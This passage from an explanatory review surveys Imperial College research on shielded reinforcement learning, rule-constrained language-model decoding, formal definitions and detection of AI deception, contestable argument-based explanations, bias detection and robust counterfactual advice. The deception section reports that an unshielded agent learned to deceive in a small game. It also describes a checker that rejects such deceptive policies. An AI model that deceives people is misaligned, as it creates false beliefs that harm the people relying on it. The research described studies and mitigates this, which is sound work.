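where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The usual way of solving this equation starts from zero and works upwards, so it underestimates the risk if it stops early. A safety proof needs an overestimate, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a method that also gives an upper bound.

The shield then gives the agent a risk limit, which it updates after every step. Suppose the limit is 0.10. An action that leads with equal chance to states with minimum risks of 0.10 and 0.04 has a risk of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07, so the shield allows it. If the minimum risks are instead 0.30 and 0.02, the action has a risk of 0.16, and the shield blocks it.

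This is slightly stricter than the actual rule, which also permits random choices whose average risk fits the limit. The agent could take the second action one time in three and the first otherwise, since 0.16/3 + 2 × 0.07/3 = 0.10. If it takes only the first action, 0.03 of the limit is left over. It can divide this between the two possible next states, for example by setting their new limits at 0.13 and 0.07, which average 0.10. The agent can therefore take more risk where doing so brings the most reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under the shield comes as close as desired to the best safe policy, provided that the risk estimates are accurate enough and the limit leaves some room.

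They tested the shield on a data-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. It kept the agent within the limit throughout training in every task. In the grid worlds the agent also earned nearly the maximum reward. Two standard methods, which penalise or constrain unsafe behaviour during learning, seemed to learn the limits but did not earn good rewards in every task. Shielded agents generally learned somewhat more slowly than unrestricted ones, and much more slowly in two tasks where the direct route ran too close to lava and the agent had to find a bridge or a way round.

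A limit of 0.01 still allows about ten failures in a thousand runs, so the user must choose a limit that suits the potential harm. The larger weakness is that the shield requires the safety dynamics in advance, meaning the probabilities that determine whether the agent reaches an unsafe state. In Pac-Man, these included the ghost's movements but not the coins, which still left more than 100,000 states. If a robot slips on a wet floor more often than the model predicts, it may exceed its limit even though the theorem still holds for the model.

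Belardinelli's group has since tried to do without a known model. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk, the backup critic, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. This is a problem early in training, when the critic has little data and the agent most needs protection. *ProSh* proposes, as future work, a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy. Its theoretical results also focus on deterministic environments, where an action always has the same effect, so they lack much of what was proved about chance for the 2025 shield.

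Other universities are working on the same problem. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the transition probabilities while the agent explores and compute a shield from the estimates. They have to decide when to recompute the shield and how much exploration to allow. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, their agent was considerably safer during training than agents using earlier methods, and performed as well. Even with these methods, an agent that isn't given information about danger in advance has to learn it from experience, and some of that experience may be harmful.

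### Enforcing rules on a language model

A similar idea works for text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) blocks every token after which the output could no longer meet a set of formal rules, made up of a grammar and logical conditions on it. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, the grammar might accept "pick up the red block", while a logical condition rules it out if the hand is already holding a block. Every completed output therefore obeys the rules, whichever model is used, and the model needs no retraining.

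A plan can obey the rules without solving the puzzle, for example by picking up a block and putting it down again. SEM-CTRL therefore adds a tree search, which tries many valid continuations and scores each finished output by its distance from the goal. The percentages below show each system's success rate on four of the tasks. The first asks for strings such as "aabccd", with equal numbers of a's and c's and equal numbers of b's and d's.

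| System | Matching strings | Graph colouring | 4×4 Sudoku | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 70B alone | 0.0% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| o4-mini | 93.3% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| SEM-CTRL with Llama 1B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% |
| SEM-CTRL with Llama 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |

Llama 1B's improvement is striking for such a small model. The comparison with o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, favors SEM-CTRL, which had the formal rules and a measure of distance from the goal to guide its search. On Blocksworld, the difference between o4-mini and SEM-CTRL with the larger Llama was not statistically significant. SEM-CTRL generated fewer tokens, 589 per Blocksworld problem against 1,545, but also spent 36 seconds per problem checking rules.

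In a further test on 50 Blocksworld problems, every plan Llama 1B produced with the rules alone was valid, but only 6% were correct. Adding the search raised this to 76%. The guarantee covers only validity. The success rate was measured by experiment and depends on the model, the search and the scoring.

A plan that SEM-CTRL scores as correct can still fail if the description of the starting position is wrong, for example if it puts the red block on the table when it is actually under the blue one. Albinhassan and colleagues also used the method to extract information from text into JSON, a standard data format. All the outputs were well formed, compared with 75% for Llama 1B alone, but a well-formed record can still contain the wrong date of birth. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no correctness score to guide the search, and the method cannot handle tasks such as summarising, where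 quality is a matter of degree.

### Defining deception

An agent could also obey every rule about the form of its output and still mislead someone. To forbid that, a designer needs to specify what counts as deception. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors, proposes a formal definition with conditions on what an agent intends and believes. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, defines when one agent has an incentive to deceive another.

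*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives an algorithm that checks for deception in a causal model of a game, a model of how the agents' choices and circumstances affect one another. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if, in some setting of the game, all of the following hold:

- S intends to cause T's decision.
- T believes φ.
- S does not believe φ.
- φ is false.

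Suppose a sales agent tells a buyer that a car's brakes are sound in order to make the sale. The agent has deceived the buyer if the brakes are worn and the buyer believes the claim but the agent does not. If a mechanic had misled the agent into believing the claim, it would be an honest mistake. If the buyer did not believe the claim, it would only be attempted deception. The agent need not believe that the brakes are bad; having no belief either way is enough. An agent that makes confident claims without regard to their truth can therefore count as deceptive when they turn out to be false.

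The algorithm assesses intention against a reference policy, an alternative way for S to behave. Roughly, S intends an effect if that effect helps explain why its policy serves its goals better than the alternative. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* used this check as a shield that rejects deceptive policies, and tested it on two small games. In the first, an agent with no safeguard learned to deceive. A shielded agent learned the best honest policy, as did an agent trained by a rival method that removes the incentive to influence the other player. In the second game, an agent could gain only by influencing the other player, so the rival method left it with nothing to learn from. The shielded agent again learned the best honest policy. A safeguard that removes all influence can therefore be too restrictive, because an honest agent may need to influence people.

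Researchers can study deception in AI systems without first deciding whether those systems have beliefs or intentions, which they may not have. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, defines deception as regularly behaving in ways that tend to create false beliefs in users, as a result of optimising for something other than truth. *AI Deception* (2025), another survey, bases its definition on the theory of animal signalling, so that deception involves false beliefs that benefit the system.

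The formal definition does not require settling whether a machine has a mind, because the algorithm works out beliefs and intentions from the game and the agents' policies. This works well in a small game where every setting and pay-off is known. For a chatbot in an open conversation, somebody would first have to build a causal model of what it responds to and what its training rewards, and a mistake in that model could make the algorithm miss deception or detect it where there is none. The behavioural definitions are easier to apply to such systems but worse at distinguishing a lie from a systematic error.

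## Explaining decisions so that people can challenge them

An AI system can follow every rule, deceive nobody, and still refuse someone a loan for a bad reason. That person needs to know the reason and have a way to challenge it. The Centre for Explainable Artificial Intelligence, where Toni and Leofante work, studies both how to explain decisions and how to let people contest them. Imperial College London says the centre's work covers explanation methods, the social sciences, and uses in healthcare, finance and law, with an emphasis on interaction between people and machines.

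Explanations often list the features that most influenced a decision, such as income or missed payments. Even an accurate list is hard for an applicant to challenge, because it doesn't show how the features affected the outcome or what would follow if one of them were wrong. Toni's group therefore builds explanations from arguments. *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, by Silverman, describes an early example, a film recommender. An argument for recommending a film might be that the user likes its director, and an argument against it might be that she has rated other dramas poorly. If she replies that she doesn't care about directors, the system gives them less weight in later recommendations.

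The group calls this contestability, a person's ability to challenge the grounds for a decision and have the decision change accordingly. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that contestability requires machines to revise how they make decisions after a successful challenge, and that most current AI is too static to do this.

### Arguments with scores

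The group's main tool is the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, a graph of arguments, some of which attack or support others. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is on its own, and a fixed rule turns the base scores into final strengths.

The rule the group uses most is DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago, Toni and two co-authors published in 2016. It first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of an argument's attackers into one number,

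A = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ),

and combines its supporters into a number S in the same way. Either number is 0 if there are no arguments of that kind. An argument with base score b then has the strength

- b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least A
- b − b(A − S) if A is larger.

So the score moves towards 1 or towards 0, by a fraction equal to the difference between the two sides.

Suppose the claim is "the lender should refuse this loan", with a base score of 0.5, and the lender refuses if the claim's final strength is above 0.5. The argument "the applicant missed several payments" supports the claim with strength 0.8, and "the applicant has a steady job" attacks it with strength 0.4. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7, so the lender refuses.

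The applicant now shows that the missed payments were probably the bank's mistake. This adds an argument of strength 0.75 that attacks the supporter, whose strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2. The claim's strength then falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.4, which reverses the decision. If the applicant had not disputed the missed payments and had instead offered a guarantor, adding a second attacker of strength 0.4, the attackers would have combined to 0.64 and the claim would have ended at 0.58, so the lender would still have refused.

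Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument against a claim, or raising the base score of one, cannot make the claim stronger. Likewise, adding an argument in its favour, or raising the base score of one, cannot make it weaker. But a challenge may have no effect. If one supporting argument already has strength 1, the combined support S is 1 regardless of the others, so an applicant who refuted a second supporting argument would gain nothing. Another rule, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of the property proved for DF-QuAD. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) instead changes how much weight each attack or support carries and leaves the base scores unchanged.

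This mathematics does not determine whether a challenge deserves to succeed. Someone still has to decide to give the bank's mistake a value of 0.75 rather than 0.1, and that person may well work for the lender.

### Language models that write the arguments

Writing such graphs by hand is slow, so Freedman and colleagues had language models do it. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, then scores each. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the system labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5. A deeper version adds an argument for and against each of the first two arguments.

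The team built three sets of true-or-false claims from existing question sets: TruthfulClaim, which covers common misconceptions; StrategyClaim, which requires several steps of reasoning; and MedClaim, which draws on medical board exams. The main experiments used 500 claims from each, half of them true, so guessing would score 50%. The baselines included direct questioning and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives the accuracy of the shallower version, averaged over the seven main models.

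| Claims | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, model scores the claim first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | 72% | 74% | 67% | 74% |
| StrategyClaim | 66% | 68% | 60% | 66% |
| MedClaim | 60% | 62% | 55% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the method performs about as well as chain of thought, which is roughly right for the last column. But when the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments count, accuracy on all three datasets is at least five points lower than for a direct answer. The gap remained with a larger model, GPT-4o, which scored 85% on MedClaim when asked directly, 74% with the arguments alone and 83% when it also scored the claim.

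In return, the user can correct the decision. In one example from StrategyClaim, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because it had scored a fallacious attacking argument at 0.9. Cutting that score to 0.5 changed the label to true.

The main objection is that the arguments a language model writes may not reflect how it computes its answers. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, cite evidence of this problem in chain-of-thought reasoning, which can leave out factors that affected the output. Freedman and colleagues reply that their system calculates the verdict from the arguments and scores, rather than asking the model for a verdict and then a justification, so the graph is a faithful explanation, as a decision tree's rules are. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) goes further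 and calls such explanations faithful by definition.

The reply is correct about the last step, from scores to verdict. It does not explain why the model gave an argument 0.9, or why it wrote that argument and not a better one. The problem is worse for the more accurate version, because the claim's starting score also comes from the model, with no argument behind it. The accuracy figures suggest that much of this version's accuracy depends on that score. A user can overrule the score but cannot find out how the model arrived at it.

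Another weakness is that a correction applies to only one case, so the system may repeat the mistake for the next person. Dejl and colleagues address this with ArgEval, which builds one general graph for each option from written guidelines. They test it on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, with nine possible treatments. Each argument has a condition. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a critical brain area or the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of everyday functioning. For each patient, ArgEval keeps the arguments whose conditions hold and computes their strengths.

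When a doctor corrects an argument, the result changes for every later patient the argument applies to. Dejl and colleagues report accuracy competitive with a reasoning model's, with a fraction of the computation. They also report a case study in which one correction substantially improved performance. A mistaken correction would spread just as widely, so a hospital would presumably want to control who can make corrections.

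### Bias detection as a debate

The same methods can also examine someone else's model. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka, Toni and colleagues, 2026) presents ABIDE, which takes one person and finds the people with the most similar records. Among these people, it compares how often the protected group and everyone else get the favourable outcome. The others' success rate supports the argument that the group is disadvantaged, and the group's own rate attacks it. The argument starts at 0, so its strength under DF-QuAD is the others' rate minus the group's, or 0 if the group's rate is higher.

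One example comes from COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants that researchers often use to study bias. Among the 100 people most similar to one African-American defendant, 50% of African-Americans and 91% of the others got the favourable prediction. Among the ten most similar, African-Americans did better, at 74% against 58%. ABIDE deals with such conflicts by checking whether each neighbourhood of similar people is large enough, whether it mixes the two groups well enough, and whether someone could have picked its members to suit a conclusion. A failed check becomes an attack on the evidence from that neighbourhood. The neighbourhood of ten was too small and too uniform, so the attacks cut its weight to zero and the finding of bias stood.

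The team first tested ABIDE on three deliberately biased models. Using neighbourhoods of 50, 100 and 200 people, it classified every case correctly. An earlier argument-based method by Madeleine Waller and co-authors also classified every case correctly for a model that rejected all women. Because it considers one feature at a time, it found no bias in a model that rejected only black women. It was 70% accurate on the third model. ABIDE's perfect score on that model is less impressive because the team had planted the bias using the same neighbourhood measure that ABIDE calculates.

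For a standard statistical model trained on COMPAS, ABIDE found bias against 77 African-American individuals, while the earlier method found it against two. For ChatGPT-4o's predictions, the counts were 129 and zero. Ayoobi and colleagues note that the first result agrees with earlier research on COMPAS, which is some reassurance. But nobody knows the right answer on real data, so a higher count could include more false alarms.

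### Advice that survives retraining

A rejected applicant may care more about what to do next than about the reasons. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you earned £2,000 more". Most methods look for the smallest such change, which would only just get the applicant approved. If the lender then retrains its model, that change may no longer be enough.

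A small change to a model can invalidate advice based on it, as in this example adapted from *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024). A lender multiplies savings by one weight and debts by another, both equal to 1, and approves a loan if the weighted savings are at least as large as the weighted debts. It refuses an applicant with £5,000 in savings and £7,000 in debts, and advises saving £2,000 more. The applicant does so, but retraining has meanwhile changed the weight on savings to 0.9 and the weight on debts to 1.1. The weighted savings are now £6,300 and the weighted debts are £7,700, so the lender refuses again.

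Jiang, Leofante, Rago and Toni call a counterfactual x′ robust to model change, for a limit δ, if

every model whose parameters each differ from the present ones by at most δ gives x′ the favourable decision.

In the example, the worst-case weights for δ = 0.1 are 0.9 and 1.1. Savings of £8,600 would pass, since 0.9 × £8,600 is £7,740. The robust advice is therefore to save £3,600 more, including the extra £1,600 needed for the guarantee.

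For a neural network, the team replaces every parameter with a range and uses a solver to find the lowest score that x′ could receive. The constraints are close to those Lomuscio and Maganti used for ReLU networks, but here the input stays fixed and the network varies. One of the team's methods, MCE-R, tries counterfactuals further and further from the applicant until one passes the check. Another, RNCE, searches the training data for the nearest real record that passes, and can then move the counterfactual back towards the applicant as long as it still passes. RNCE always finds an answer if at least one suitable record exists.

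The team compared its methods with seven others on four datasets. These are the results for HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications, with δ = 0.02. Cost is the total change the applicant must make, measured on scaled features. A plausibility score near 1 means the suggested profile resembles real ones.

| Method | Valid after retraining | Proved robust | Cost | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
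| MCE (smallest change) | 22% | 0% | 0.014 | 1.40 |
| NNCE (nearest real record) | 36% | 0% | 0.053 | 1.05 |
| RBR | 59% | 0% | 0.038 | 1.08 |
| ST-CE | 100% | 40% | 0.078 | 1.04 |
| ROAR | 100% | 100% | 0.454 | 6.94 |
| MCE-R (Imperial) | 100% | 100% | 0.031 | 1.94 |
| RNCE (Imperial) | 100% | 100% | 0.080 | 1.04 |

The first row shows that about four in five applicants who followed the advice requiring the smallest changes would be refused again, which is alarming for any lender that gives such advice. MCE-R fixed this by requiring changes roughly twice as large, though it tended to suggest less typical profiles. RNCE's suggestions were more realistic but required larger changes. At the smaller limits used for this comparison, RNCE's advice still worked after retraining in every case on all four datasets, and MCE-R's did in at least 99.8% of cases.

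However, the figures for retraining are test results rather than guarantees. When a lender retrains from scratch, the parameters can move arbitrarily far, so no fixed δ is certain to cover the new model. Jiang and colleagues chose δ by raising it until the advice remained valid after retraining on a separate set of cases. Their networks had only two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units. Even so, raising δ from 0.02 to 0.04 on HELOC increased the time a basic version of RNCE took for 20 applicants from 33 seconds to 11 minutes. The method needs full access to the model and the training data, and it works only for models that a solver can represent exactly. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods with formal guarantees in general.

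In an independent comparison, *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested RNCE and five other robust methods against eight kinds of model change on four datasets. RNCE's advice stayed valid for 97.9% to 99.2% of retrained and redesigned models, depending on the dataset. They attribute this to the way they retrained the models and not to RNCE's certificate, which covers only small parameter changes. On one dataset, another method with that kind of certificate kept 94% of its advice valid under small changes, but only 11% when they retrained the network from a new random start. RobX, which tests whether the current model's decision is stable near the suggested profile, never fell below 99.4%, though its strictest setting required applicants to make the largest changes. For a lender that retrains from scratch, a good heuristic may therefore be at least as useful as a certificate.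 A lender could also simply promise to honour its advice for six months.

### Evidence from users

There is little evidence on whether people can use these methods to catch and correct a bad decision. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations of their system but did not report any, and Ayoobi and colleagues left user studies of ABIDE to future work. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding and trust, but they measured only the explanations themselves. More trust may not be a good result, since people are less likely to challenge a wrong decision if they trust it.

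The nearest positive result from Imperial concerns a different technique. Silverman reports an experiment by Stephen Muggleton, then Professor of Machine Learning, and colleagues at the University of Bamberg. People struggled with a set of logical tasks on their own and did better after studying rules that a machine-learning system had written. The experiment tested whether people could learn from correct rules, but someone contesting a loan decision has to notice that the machine's reasons are wrong, which is probably harder.
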